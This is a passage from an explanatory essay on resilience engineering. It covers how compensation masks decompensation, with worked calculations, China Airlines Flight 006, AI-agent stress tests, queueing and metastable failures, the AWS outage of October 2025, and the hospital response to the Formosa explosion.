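Where slowing down does occur, other fluctuations can hide it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyze what happens when a measurement mixes the part of a system that is losing stability with a part that isn't. Suppose the first part contributes 1 unit of variance and the second contributes 99. If the first grows tenfold, total variance rises only from 100 to 109. The signal becomes obvious only very near the tipping point, and an analyst who doesn't know about the mixture will think the system is further from tipping than it is. People who work harder to offset a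 growing problem can also keep a measurement steady.

The statistics can also fall before a sudden shift or give false alarms. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems in which the range of safe states shrinks while the pull back toward normal gets stronger. Variance and autocorrelation then fall as a sudden shift becomes more likely. *Early warning signals* (2013) describes a model in which both rise as grazing increases, but the prey population declines smoothly and never collapses. According to *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026), random disturbances that are correlated over time can also look like slowing down.

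Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested whether critical slowing down could predict the collapse of honeybee colonies. Their mathematical models of colonies had a tipping point that should produce slowing down. In simulations of 10,000 days (more than 27 years), the signals were statistically significant, but detecting them reliably required longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. Temperature records from real hives also showed signs of slowing down, but these signs were poor at distinguishing colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a modest one.

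A company using these statistics would therefore need to check them against both services that failed and services that stayed up. Even a reliable signal would be of little use for measuring graceful extensibility, because slow recovery from small disturbances doesn't show whether a team could find a new response to a large one.

### Stress tests for AI agents

Large disturbances are easier to study in a simulator, where researchers can apply them deliberately. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, the August 2026 comparison of ten methods for controlling AI agents, used 400 simulated household tasks. The researchers altered the agents' surroundings, the objects they handled and the wording of their instructions, with a stress level from 0 to 1.

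One study measured an agent's performance at each stress level against minimum standards for task progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. It expressed each result as a ratio, where 1 means the agent just meets the standard. The average of the lowest few ratios, minus 1, is the agent's operating margin. Its stress capacity is the highest stress level at which this margin is at least zero.

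Averaging can hide a failure. If an agent's two lowest ratios are 0.9 for safety and 1.2 for progress, their average is 1.05, so the agent passes with a margin of 0.05 even though it missed the safety standard. The researchers chose an average so that the score wouldn't depend entirely on the worst ratio, but they also define a stricter check that does. The stricter check seems more suitable for a robot that can hurt somebody.

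In the stress test, some methods with similar success rates had very different stress capacities. AgentEvolver succeeded on 48.8% of tasks and had a stress capacity of 0.21, while the baseline method succeeded on 53.0% and had a stress capacity of 0.79. CycleVLA had a high stress capacity of 0.72 but succeeded on only 22.2% of tasks, so a high capacity didn't guarantee good performance. As with the failing autopilot, the margin is only informative alongside a measure of how well the agent does its job.

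Stress capacity, the researchers' measure of graceful extensibility, is closer to robustness in Woods's sense, because they chose the kinds of disturbance in advance. One of their improvements, though useful, was likewise a planned response to a failure they had already seen. Agents under high stress sometimes kept waiting without making progress, so the researchers added a monitor that detects this and prompts the agent to act or stop. With the monitor, the completion score rose from 0.833 to 0.917, while recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6.

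The researchers' interpretation has some merit, because a disturbance they planned could still be new to the agent, and an agent that finds its own way around it has extended what it can do. To measure this ability, researchers could keep a whole category of disturbance secret from developers, then check whether successful agents used responses that nobody had built in or trained. Each category would work only once, since developers could prepare for it afterward.

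Strigini gives a more general reason not to rely on preset tests. No single scale captures how stressful an environment is, so a system that achieves 99% availability in a test may do worse in conditions that look milder. A system that outperforms another in the test may also do worse than it in use. He still sees some value in such tests, because they check that certain precautions are in place, including precautions against events that have never happened. Tests on a graded scale of stress are worth running for the same reason, as long as nobody assumes that the limit they measure also applies to surprises.

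### What remaining capacity means for a team

Counting the people who are free isn't enough to measure a team's remaining capacity, as Stephens and colleagues' work on hospitals shows. Emergency departments place some patients in beds and others in chairs, so that staff can quickly shift their attention to the sicker patients if demand surges. Intensive care units identify "bumpable" patients, who are well enough to move to a less intensive ward, so a unit with every bed full may still be able to take another patient. Records can also understate capacity, because some units reserve beds they don't immediately need.

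For the payment team at noon, remaining capacity included the second engineer, the feature switch, the reviews that could wait and the database specialists it could have called. The team can't simply add these together, because the value of each depends on what the next demand is and how soon the team has to respond. The specialists would be invaluable if the database failed but little help with a faulty payment terminal, and they might take half an hour to join. Similarly, a free hospital bed is of little use without a nurse.

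Even with an agreed unit, measuring the remaining capacity would require a known upper limit, like an actuator's stop. Woods describes the limits of organizations as uncertain and continually changing, and they can change within a single shift as people get tired. Margin is the distance between a system's current operation and its limit. Strigini points out that engineers can often define the limit of a computer network as the load at which congestion starts, but that it is hard to say what "stretched to breaking point" means for an organization. Flexibility is even harder to measure, because in a real crisis that would require knowing how events would have gone if the organization hadn't reorganized.

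Some researchers use indirect indicators instead, such as management's commitment to safety or how well an organization learns. Strigini describes a large project that surveyed ships' crews about safety culture to check the answers against accidents and near misses. If the two matched well, the surveys could serve as a warning that a particular ship had become too dangerous. But he reports a concern in resilience engineering that managers will try to improve the indicator itself, which may have little to do with how the organization performs in a crisis.

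A team can get a more useful number by specifying a demand and a deadline. The payment company could ask how many more full disks its engineers could start fixing within ten minutes without abandoning other urgent work. At eight in the morning the answer was two, and by half past two it was zero. For database failures, the answer at eight might be one, if each repair needs both engineers. The company could track each answer from week to week, but it couldn't combine the answers into a single score or compare them with a hospital's count of free beds.

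## Decompensation: why performance holds steady and then collapses

The payments chart stayed flat while the on-call team used up its capacity for maneuver. The word "decompensation" comes from medicine, where the same pattern occurs. When a patient bleeds internally, the heart beats faster and blood vessels in the skin and gut narrow, which can keep blood pressure close to normal for a while. If the bleeding continues, the heart and vessels reach their limit, blood pressure drops, and the patient decompensates. A nurse who checks only blood pressure may notice nothing until then, but a racing pulse shows how hard the body is working.

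Woods and Cook generalized this into a two-phase pattern, in which automatic responses hide a growing disturbance until they reach their limit. It can occur wherever a disturbance keeps growing and the response to it has a limit, whether in a patient, an autopilot or a hospital ward.

### How late is too late to call for help

Suppose a disturbance grows by 2 units a minute and a system can offset up to 100 units. Output stays normal until minute 50. If help takes 15 minutes to arrive, somebody has to call for it by minute 35, when the system is using 70% of its capacity and output is still normal.

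More generally, if the disturbance grows at rate r, the system can offset C units and help takes L minutes, the last safe moment to call is

t = C / r − L

At that moment the system still has r × L units unused, which is 30 in this example. If the disturbance grows twice as fast, somebody has to call for help by minute 10, with 60 units unused. At 7 units a minute the system saturates after about 14 minutes, so help can't arrive in time even if somebody calls at the start.

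Many organizations wait for output to fall before they act. Suppose normal output is 100, each unit of disturbance the system fails to offset lowers output by one unit, and an alarm sounds when output has dropped by 10. The alarm sounds at minute 55, and output has fallen to 60 by the time help arrives at minute 70. If the system had no ability to compensate, output would also be 60 when help arrived, but help would arrive at minute 20.

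The two cases differ in how much the helpers may have to handle. The disturbance is 40 units at minute 20 and 140 units at minute 70. If the original system keeps working, the helpers only have to make up the missing 40 units in either case. If its exhausted staff have to stop, the helpers have to handle all 140.

### Why the fall can be so fast

Masking explains why a drop in performance surprises people, but not why the drop is fast. In the example, output falls by 2 units a minute after saturation, the same rate at which it would have fallen from the start without compensation, and takes another 50 minutes to reach zero. Compensation delayed the decline without making it faster, so a sudden collapse needs a second cause.

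One possibility is that compensation weakens under strain. The heart of a bleeding patient needs blood too, so as blood pressure falls, the heart muscle gets less oxygen and pumps less strongly, which lowers the pressure further. Suppose similarly that every unit of shortfall reduces the system's capacity by 0.2 units a minute. The shortfall S then grows at 2 + 0.2S units a minute, and t minutes after saturation it is

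S = 10 × (e^(0.2t) − 1)

The table compares this with a system whose capacity stays at 100 and one that stops compensating entirely when it reaches its limit.

| Output at | Minute 49 | Minute 50 | Minute 55 | Minute 60 | Minute 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 76 |
| Capacity weakens | 100 | 100 | 83 | 36 | 0 |
| Compensation stops | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

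All three systems look identical until minute 50. When capacity weakens, the alarm sounds at about minute 53 and output reaches zero less than nine minutes later, so help that takes 15 minutes arrives too late. An accelerating disturbance, such as a failure that grows exponentially, can also turn a decline into a collapse.

Compensation can start to weaken before saturation, which brings forward the deadline for calling for help. Suppose the staff begin to tire at minute 25 and their capacity falls by 1 unit a minute from then on. They reach their limit just before minute 42, so the last safe moment to call is about minute 27. A manager who believes the staff can still offset 100 units will think it is safe to wait until minute 35, and help will arrive about eight minutes after output has started to fall.

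### China Airlines Flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the flight recorder to work out what happened next and published its findings in the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

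The aircraft had more thrust on the left than on the right, so it tended to roll to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, which moves panels on the wings. It could turn the wheel by at most 22.9 degrees, and it couldn't use the rudder.

| Time | Wheel position | Unused share of autopilot's range | Bank of the wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 69% | 2° left |
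| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 13% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 0% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at its limit | 0% | level |
| 10:14:33 | at its limit | 0% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | captain switches off autopilot | not applicable | 64° right |

In the 40 seconds after 10:12:30, the autopilot used up most of its remaining range while the bank changed by one degree. Fifteen seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, the wings were level as the aircraft rolled from a slight left bank to a steep right one. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

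The autopilot masked only part of the problem, though. It held the aircraft's altitude, but airspeed kept falling, and the captain noticed. He concentrated on the airspeed indicator and tried to lower the nose, first through the autopilot and then by switching it off and flying by hand. By then, the instrument next to the airspeed indicator had been showing a growing right bank for about 50 seconds. The captain had no obvious warning at first because of the autopilot, but he missed the later signs because he was distracted. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

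The second ingredient appears in the recorder data. The aircraft took 35 seconds to roll from level to 23 degrees, but only 17 more to reach 64 degrees. According to the NTSB, correcting for a lost engine without the rudder makes an aircraft slip sideways, which adds drag and slows it further. Airspeed fell from 251 to 221 knots between the engine failure and the moment the captain switched off the autopilot. The force on a control surface varies with the square of airspeed, so a given wheel position had roughly 22% less effect by then. The autopilot's correction probably caused only part of the loss of airspeed, because the aircraft was at 41,000 feet, above its three-engine cruising altitude of 37,000, and would have struggled to hold its speed anyway.

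The remaining compensation disappeared after the captain switched off the autopilot. The wheel returned to center within about four seconds, and at ten seconds it was 59 degrees to the right, in the direction of the roll. The NTSB concluded that he had become disoriented. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, and parts of its tail broke off. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

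The aircraft and its crew still had capacity for maneuver after the autopilot had run out. The rudder had enough range to counter the engine failure, and using it was the procedure in Boeing's training manual. The first officer had no tasks on the engine checklists, and a relief captain was resting at the back of the flight deck.

An alert based on how much range the autopilot had left, like the capacity-triggered handover that Eraslan and colleagues tested, might have prompted the crew to intervene earlier. If it had sounded when the autopilot had used 80% of its range, the captain would have had at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* recommends displays that show pilots whether automation is approaching an operational boundary and how to intervene. The wheel on Flight 006 showed how close the autopilot was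 to its limit, but the captain's hands weren't on it and he didn't regularly look at it.

In slides on complexity, Woods (2019) attributes failure to "brittle systems, not erratic people", which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's verdict. The same engine had lost power at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and each time the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued safely, so the crew's actions made a difference. But a system can also fairly be called brittle if its safety depends on a busy captain noticing the angle of a control wheel he isn't holding.

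### Automation that covers for other automation

In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to look for patterns across them. They used what they call automation-centered process tracing, which follows how each event unfolded with a focus on the automation. They wanted to see how mismatches between the roles of people, the roles of machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved.

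Two of the findings that Woods lists from the study concern masking. One automated system can hide another's misbehavior or incorrect settings. A system that compensates for another's misbehavior can also take the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. For example, suppose a faulty system partly extends the panels that slow an aircraft down, and a second system adds engine power to hold the speed. The speed looks right, but by the time the crew discovers the fault, the engines may be close to full power, with little to spare for dealing with the panels.

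Layers of compensation also make effort harder to see. Suppose the 100 units of capacity in the worked example come from two automated systems of 50 units each, and the second takes over only what the first can't handle. The second system does nothing until minute 25. At minute 35, the last safe moment to call for help, it is using only 20 of its 50 units. An operator watching the second system would see 60% of its capacity unused and might reasonably decide to wait. Woods lists this problem among the study's themes and notes that people monitoring automation that itself monitors automation need new ways to see what is going on.

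Rayo and colleagues also found that backups can be less independent than they look, because complex connections between automated systems can hide a shared point of failure. The crew then has less capacity in reserve than the design suggests. Safety systems can make things worse by missing a problem, which delays the diagnosis, or by raising a false alert that prompts the wrong action. When crews have difficulty managing the automation, the transfer of control to them can be "bumpy, large, and late". Flight 006 fits this description, since the captain took over in a 64-degree bank.

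The researchers drew these findings from events in which something had already gone wrong, so the findings are good evidence that automation sometimes hides problems, but they can't show how often. Autopilots also correct many disturbances that never develop into incidents. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, acknowledged that new cockpit technology had improved safety in some ways. Rayo and colleagues found that when automation misbehaves, crews play a central role in resolving the problem by changing which automated systems are in control.

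### Why fire commanders keep a reserve

Woods and Branlat use a practical rule from firefighting as one of their main illustrations of how to deal with decompensation. A commander at a city fire can ask for more crews, but they take time to arrive and the fire may grow in the meantime, so a commander who waits until the need is definite asks too late. Commanders therefore keep a tactical reserve and try to avoid "all hands" situations, in which every crew at the scene is already busy.

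The reserve has to cover the growth in demand until help arrives, which is r × L, or 30 units in the worked example. A commander who is unsure of r or L needs a larger reserve. If the fire might grow by 3 units a minute and help might take 20 minutes, the reserve should be 60 units, so the commander should call for help when 40 of the 100 units are in use.

Some calls made this early will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the burden of each call is 1 unit, whether or not the commander needs the extra crews, and the harm from being caught without them is 20. If an early call prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing help is above 1 in 20. At a fire where that chance is 10%, the commander should call, even though nine out of ten such calls will look like a waste afterward. A fire department that criticizes commanders for unnecessary calls teaches them to wait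 until it is too late.

The second engineer was the payment team's reserve. At two o'clock a fourth fault took up his time, leaving the team in an all-hands situation. If the team had treated this as the signal to call the database specialists, who might take half an hour to join, the specialists would have arrived at half past two, just as the database slowed down. The team couldn't have got that signal from the payments chart, which was still flat.

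The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows how fast a problem will grow or how long help will take. It also assumes that help is available, but a commander can't call crews who are already at another fire.

### When adaptation hides a deficit

Robert Wears and Charles Vincent, who studied patient safety, objected to the enthusiasm for resilience, arguing that relying on people's adaptation hides deficits and burdens staff. Suppose a hospital ward has too few infusion pumps, and its nurses borrow some from another ward every night. Patients get their drugs on time, so managers see no reason to buy more pumps. Meanwhile, the nurses miss breaks and walk the corridors to fetch them.

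Compensating for a problem can take a lot of time without affecting any measure of output. Suppose one of the payment company's programs has a known defect, and an engineer has to spend half an hour restarting it every two hours. That takes three hours of a 12-hour shift, half the time an average incident needs. If the defect spreads to a second program, the restarts take six hours, and the pair can handle three incidents instead of four. On most days, customers still won't notice anything.

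Woods's theory is consistent with much of this. In his slides, Woods describes the extra adaptive capacity that people provide as "usually hidden or under-appreciated", and according to his fluency law, managers will underestimate the work of people who cope well. The theory also gives managers a reason to buy the pumps. A shortage that recurs every night is no longer a surprise, and working around it leaves nurses less time to deal with real surprises. Fixing known deficits therefore increases a ward's capacity to handle problems nobody expected.

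This is a good answer to the charge that the theory encourages managers to leave deficits in place, but it is less helpful to a manager who doesn't know about them. Nurses may not report a workaround if it breaks a rule, or if they expect to be given more work once they are seen to cope. If they stopped borrowing pumps to make the shortage visible, patients would suffer. A safer approach is to let them keep borrowing, record each time they do it, and have managers treat repeated entries as a fault to repair.

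The complaint about burdens is harder to answer. The theory gives a hospital a reason to avoid exhausting its nurses, because exhausted nurses have less capacity to adapt. But a hospital that could easily replace nurses who quit might wear them out without losing much capacity. The nurses would still have a legitimate complaint about fairness, which the theory doesn't address.

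## Many demands at once: queues, bursts and backlogs that feed themselves

Nurses who fetch pumps from another ward may lose only an hour or so a night. In a unit that is already busy, even that small loss can cause long delays, because demands arrive irregularly and have to wait when nobody is free.

### Why delays grow so quickly near full load

Suppose the payment company has one specialist who investigates disputed payments and can close 10 cases a day on average. If λ is the average number of new cases a day and μ is the number the specialist can close, the mean time from a case's arrival to its resolution is

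W = 1 / (μ − λ)

At 5 arrivals a day, a case takes 0.2 days on average. At 9 arrivals, it takes 1 day. At 9.9 arrivals, which is 10% more work for the specialist, it takes 10 days.

Randomness causes the delay, and lecture notes from TU Eindhoven describe its "sometimes devastating consequences" in this kind of queue. If cases arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a day, no case would wait, even at 9.9 arrivals a day. With irregular arrivals, the specialist has nothing to do on some mornings and can't save those hours for an afternoon when five cases come in together. As the load rises, fewer idle hours remain for catching up.

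The formula comes from the M/M/1 queue, the simplest standard model of waiting. NUS's *M/M/1 Model*, a university teaching note, lists the model's assumptions. Jobs arrive independently at a constant average rate, and the time each job takes varies randomly, following an exponential distribution. One server handles all the jobs, and any number can arrive or wait. Numeric Jungle's *Queueing Lab 1* (2026) adds that the average arrival rate must be below the server's capacity and that the formulas describe a queue that has settled into equilibrium.

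The effect of the queue's starting state fades over roughly 1/(√μ − √λ)², which is 38 days at 9 arrivals a day and about 11 years at 9.9. A manager who loaded the specialist to 99% and checked the delay after a month would find it well below 10 days, and might conclude that the workload was fine.

### When a burst never clears

Suppose 8 cases arrive on a normal day. Then a shop charges its customers twice, and 40 extra cases come in at once. The specialist has spare capacity for 2 cases a day, so the backlog takes 20 days to clear on average. Someone who files a claim just after the burst waits about four days for the specialist to reach it. If a second burst arrives within the 20 days, its cases add to whatever is left of the first backlog.

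Now suppose that waiting creates work. Customers who hear nothing file their claims again, so each waiting case produces 0.1 extra tasks a day, and each extra task takes as long as a case and joins the same queue. A backlog of B cases then changes each day by

8 + 0.1B − 10 = 0.1B − 2

This is zero when B is 20, so smaller backlogs shrink and larger ones grow. A backlog of 10 clears in about a week and one of 19 in about a month. The burst of 40 never clears, even though the specialist is working as fast as ever and the shop fixed its mistake on the first day. After t days the backlog is 20 + 20e^(0.1t) cases, which is 74 after ten days and 168 after twenty.

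| New cases a day | Mean time per case, without duplicates | Time to clear 40 extra cases, without duplicates | Backlog above which duplicates cause growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 8 days | 50 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 20 days | 20 |
| 9 | 1 day | 40 days | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 400 days | 1 |

All the figures in the table depend on spare capacity, μ − λ. A manager who sees that the specialist is idle a fifth of the time might add one more case a day. The average delay would rise from half a day to a day, which customers would hardly notice, but the largest backlog the desk could recover from would fall by half.

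Chance alone could also push the desk past its threshold. At 8 arrivals a day, even a queue without duplicates contains 20 or more cases about 1% of the time.

Limiting new cases works best early. On the first day, the backlog of 40 would shrink if the company accepted fewer than 6 new cases a day. After ten days, it would have to accept fewer than 3. After two weeks, there are about 100 cases and duplicates alone use all of the specialist's capacity, so even turning away every new customer would only stop the backlog from growing. The company would then have to add staff, throw out the duplicates or persuade customers to stop filing them. If telling customers when to expect an answer cut the extra tasks from 0.1 to 0.04 per waiting case, the threshold would rise from 20 to 50 waiting cases.

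Real customers eventually give up, so the backlog wouldn't grow exponentially forever. The calculation is a better guide to whether a backlog will start to grow than to how large it will get.

### Metastable failures in software

Computers can create a backlog like this in seconds. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock overloads a system, and the system's reactions keep it overloaded after the shock has passed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term for this class of software outages. Brooker (2021) praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in health care, control systems and operations research already knew the problem well.

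*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds tries again, up to three times. For 200 seconds, requests arrived at 20 a second, and then the rate returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue was still full. Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one takes around 10 seconds to reach the front, by which time the client has given up on it and sent another. The server stays busy, but almost all its work goes to requests that clients have already given up on.

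Without retries, this couldn't happen. In a plain M/M/1 queue, a backlog of any size tends to shrink whenever arrivals average less than capacity. When Alvaro and colleagues limited new requests to 8 a second, the simulated server recovered quickly.

Engineers have seen the same pattern in many real outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and the outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. Companies tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the survey is good evidence that metastable failures can be severe, but it can't show what share of all software failures are metastable.

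Huang and colleagues also explain why companies run systems that can fail in this way. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. This is very efficient, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Requests then time out before their answers can refill the cache, so the overload continues.

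They derive a normal load below which a metastable failure is impossible. It is the system's capacity divided by w, the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the work. With at most two retries per request, w is 3, so the system is safe below a third of its capacity, but no load is safe if retries are unlimited.

This guarantee is expensive because most of the system would usually sit idle. It is also cautious. The server that Alvaro and colleagues simulated recovered at a load of 8 requests a second, but the guarantee covers only loads below 2.5, because three retries make w equal to 4. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining queueing models with more detailed simulations to find out when a particular service is vulnerable.

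Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argued in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (June 2026) that overload is only a symptom. In their account, the underlying fault is that each component destabilizes the others by trying to stabilize itself after a shock. For example, a client retries to get its answer, and the server works through every request in its queue, including repeats of requests it has already served. This is close to what Woods and Branlat call working at cross-purposes.

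In their example, a server handles 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A small surge causes only a brief disruption, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that serving original requests before retries can remove the failure. The dispute desk could do the same by checking for an existing claim before opening a new one. This is probably better than turning customers away, but somebody has to build the check before the burst. During an outage, reducing the load may be the quickest option engineers have.

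### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region that lasted most of October 20, 2025, although engineers had repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m.

The trigger was a fault at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19 in the automation that maintains DNS records, which computers use to look up each other's addresses. One copy of a program had fallen unusually far behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up. This left the region's main address for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, with an empty record that the automation couldn't repair. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM.

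EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, didn't recover when the database did. For each physical server, a management program keeps a lease that it has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. EC2 can't start new virtual servers on a machine without a current lease, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it then queued further attempts. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse".

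AWS had no established procedure for this recovery. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again. Because the engineers did both together, the account doesn't show whether limiting the work alone would have been enough.

The recovery then created another backlog. Newly started virtual servers needed network settings, and the program that distributes those settings had hours of delayed updates to work through. The program slowed down at 6:21 and returned to normal at 10:36. AWS mentions no feedback loop here, so this may have been an ordinary burst like the 40 cases without duplicates.

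Those delays set off a feedback loop in AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and use health checks to identify equipment that isn't working. Some new servers came into use before their network settings arrived, so checks failed even when the equipment behind them was healthy. Equipment repeatedly went out of service and came back, which added to the load on the checking system. This delayed further checks and triggered an automatic failover, which was meant to protect customers but took even more capacity away. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 AM.

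The fault lasted about two and a half hours, but EC2 wasn't fully back to normal until 1:50 PM, more than eleven hours after the fault was repaired. AWS has since promised to test how the lease system recovers, limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and restrict incoming work according to the length of the queue. AWS doesn't publish its queue lengths, so outsiders can't tell how close they usually are to the length that would trigger this restriction.

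### The hospital nearest the Formosa explosion

At 8:32 PM on June 27, 2015, colored cornstarch powder exploded at a party in the Formosa Fun Coast water park in New Taipei City, Taiwan, injuring 499 people. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs how four hospitals responded, using patient records and interviews with 34 people.

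The nearest of the four was the Tamsui branch of Mackay Memorial Hospital, about 20 minutes away by car. Its emergency department had 32 places and already held 43 patients. It received 60 burn patients in all, the first at 9:07 PM, before the staff had clear news of the explosion. At 11:15 PM the department held 88 patients, nearly three times its number of places. Twenty of the burn patients needed breathing tubes there. The hospital had no burn beds, and its 53 intensive-care beds were 95% full on average.

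Doctors and nurses found extra capacity in several ways:

- An emergency physician called in doctors from elsewhere in the hospital to help insert breathing tubes.
- Staff gave people with minor burns simple treatment in the triage area, and opened meeting rooms and shower rooms where they could rinse their own burns.
- The head nurse borrowed equipment without going through the usual procedures, and took stretchers from ambulances.
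- Doctors handed over transferred patients by word of mouth and left most of the paperwork for later.

Some of these measures caused new shortages. Chuang, Woods and Hou (2022), in *Adaptation Patterns to Cope with Burn Mass Casualty Incidents*, traced these effects at the Tamsui hospital and Taipei Hospital. At Tamsui, inserting breathing tubes in the emergency department used up equipment and left patients waiting there for intensive-care beds, taking up space needed for new arrivals. A plastic surgeon suggested postponing burn ointment so that patients could move to wards sooner. This freed space but delayed the demand for ointment, and a young doctor who foresaw a shortage ordered an urgent delivery. Staff began with the ordinary registration system, which led to duplicate and missing patient identities.

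The hospital regained control once a senior manager arrived, about 50 minutes after the first wave, and reorganized the department. He cleared chairs out of the waiting room, restricted access and had staff hang a visible identity sheet by each bed. None of the doctors and nurses in the first wave had been free to stand back and do this.

Taipei Hospital avoided a shortage of space in its emergency department. Its vice president saw a news report and called in managers before any burn patients arrived, and staff moved other patients into the lobby early instead of shifting a few at a time. But the hospital received half as many burn patients as Tamsui, and the first arrived almost an hour later, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the early action helped.

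Tamsui's emergency department resumed regular work at 2 AM, after about five hours of overload. Across all 36 hospitals that took in victims, 15 of the 499 died, a low rate compared with similar disasters, though it doesn't show how many lives the improvised measures saved. According to Chuang and colleagues, most of the adaptations came from individual initiative and changes to normal procedures, not from a practiced disaster plan. This is good evidence that graceful extensibility mattered in this case. Chuang and colleagues also warn that exhaustion might have driven staff away if the overload had lasted much longer.

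### Why scarcity and trouble create more work

A shortage can also add to the work outside emergencies. Richard Cook, a physician who worked with Woods, described an everyday case in *Being Bumpable* (2006), his study of an intensive care unit. Admitting a patient is a simple decision when the unit has free beds, but when it is full or nearly full, doctors have to work out which patients they could "bump" to another ward, and revise that judgment as patients get better or worse.

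One admission can then require a chain of moves. To admit a patient after surgery, the unit may have to transfer another patient to a general ward, which may first have to send one of its own patients home. Each move requires a medical judgment, a free bed and a conversation with another team. Planning ahead makes a sudden admission easier to handle, but it takes time from the doctors who treat the patients.

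The M/M/1 queue leaves this out because it treats capacity as fixed. If sorting and tracking each waiting case took a hundredth of the dispute specialist's day, the specialist would close 0.1 fewer cases a day for every case waiting. This would affect the backlog in the same way as the duplicates, with the same threshold of 20.

Woods and Emily Patterson described a related pattern, which they called escalation, in *How Unexpected Events Produce an Escalation of Cognitive and Coordinative Demands* (2001). As a problem spreads through a system, the people in charge have more readings to watch, more possible causes to consider and more people to inform, and less time to do it all. Computer tools that are only awkward on a quiet day can become a serious burden, because operators have to search through screens when they are already short of time.

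The payment team's afternoon shows how this happens. A full disk at nine needs one engineer and a runbook. By half past two, anyone trying to save the database would also have to find out which of the day's fixes had affected it, tell the help desk what to say to customers and brief the specialists. If the briefing takes 15 minutes and the only person who can give it is also the only person who can slow the damage, nobody slows the damage for those 15 minutes, and the specialists can help only afterwards.

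Case studies support escalation as a description of difficult incidents, but they don't establish how quickly the demands grow. Preparation can reduce these demands. If the payment engineers had kept a running list of the day's changes, briefing a colleague might have taken two minutes. Someone whose only job is to coordinate can spare the people doing the work from constant questions, as the manager at Tamsui did when he took over the layout of the department.

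### Refusing and postponing work

The dispute desk can avoid a runaway backlog by refusing new claims before the backlog reaches its threshold. If it stopped accepting claims whenever it had 15 on hand, it would turn away about 2% of new claims on ordinary days, or one every six days, and at least 25 of the 40 customers in the burst.

Those customers have legitimate claims, and some will try again. A refusal reduces the load only if it takes much less time than the work and people don't immediately come back. If each refusal takes a tenth as long as a case, 100 refusals use up the specialist's whole day. A good refusal therefore includes a time to return, with the times spread out so that everybody doesn't come back at once.

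An emergency department can't simply turn away someone with severe burns. After the Formosa explosion, managers at overloaded hospitals asked the emergency operations center to stop sending them patients. This helps only if other hospitals have room.

Giving urgent work priority is less drastic, but it shifts the delay to customers with less urgent cases. Suppose 9 disputes arrive each day, 6 of them urgent, and the specialist always interrupts other work for an urgent case. Urgent cases then take 0.25 days on average and the others take 2.5 days. The company may well prefer this arrangement, but the average over all cases is still 1 day, as it was without priorities.

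Postponed work also has to be done later. If the specialist sets aside the 3 less urgent cases each day for two weeks, 42 cases will be waiting. If the specialist then has time for only 1 extra case a day, clearing them will take six weeks. During its outage, AWS delayed some background jobs on Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, to favor requests that somebody was waiting on. It had enough capacity again by 11:27 AM but didn't finish the delayed jobs until 2:15 PM.

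Dropping work altogether avoids this second burst, but only some work is safe to drop. The dispute desk loses nothing by deleting duplicates. If the payment engineers never write the reviews they postponed at noon, they save several hours but may miss the cause of the next outage. Rushed staff can also misjudge which work is unimportant, especially if they know little about it.

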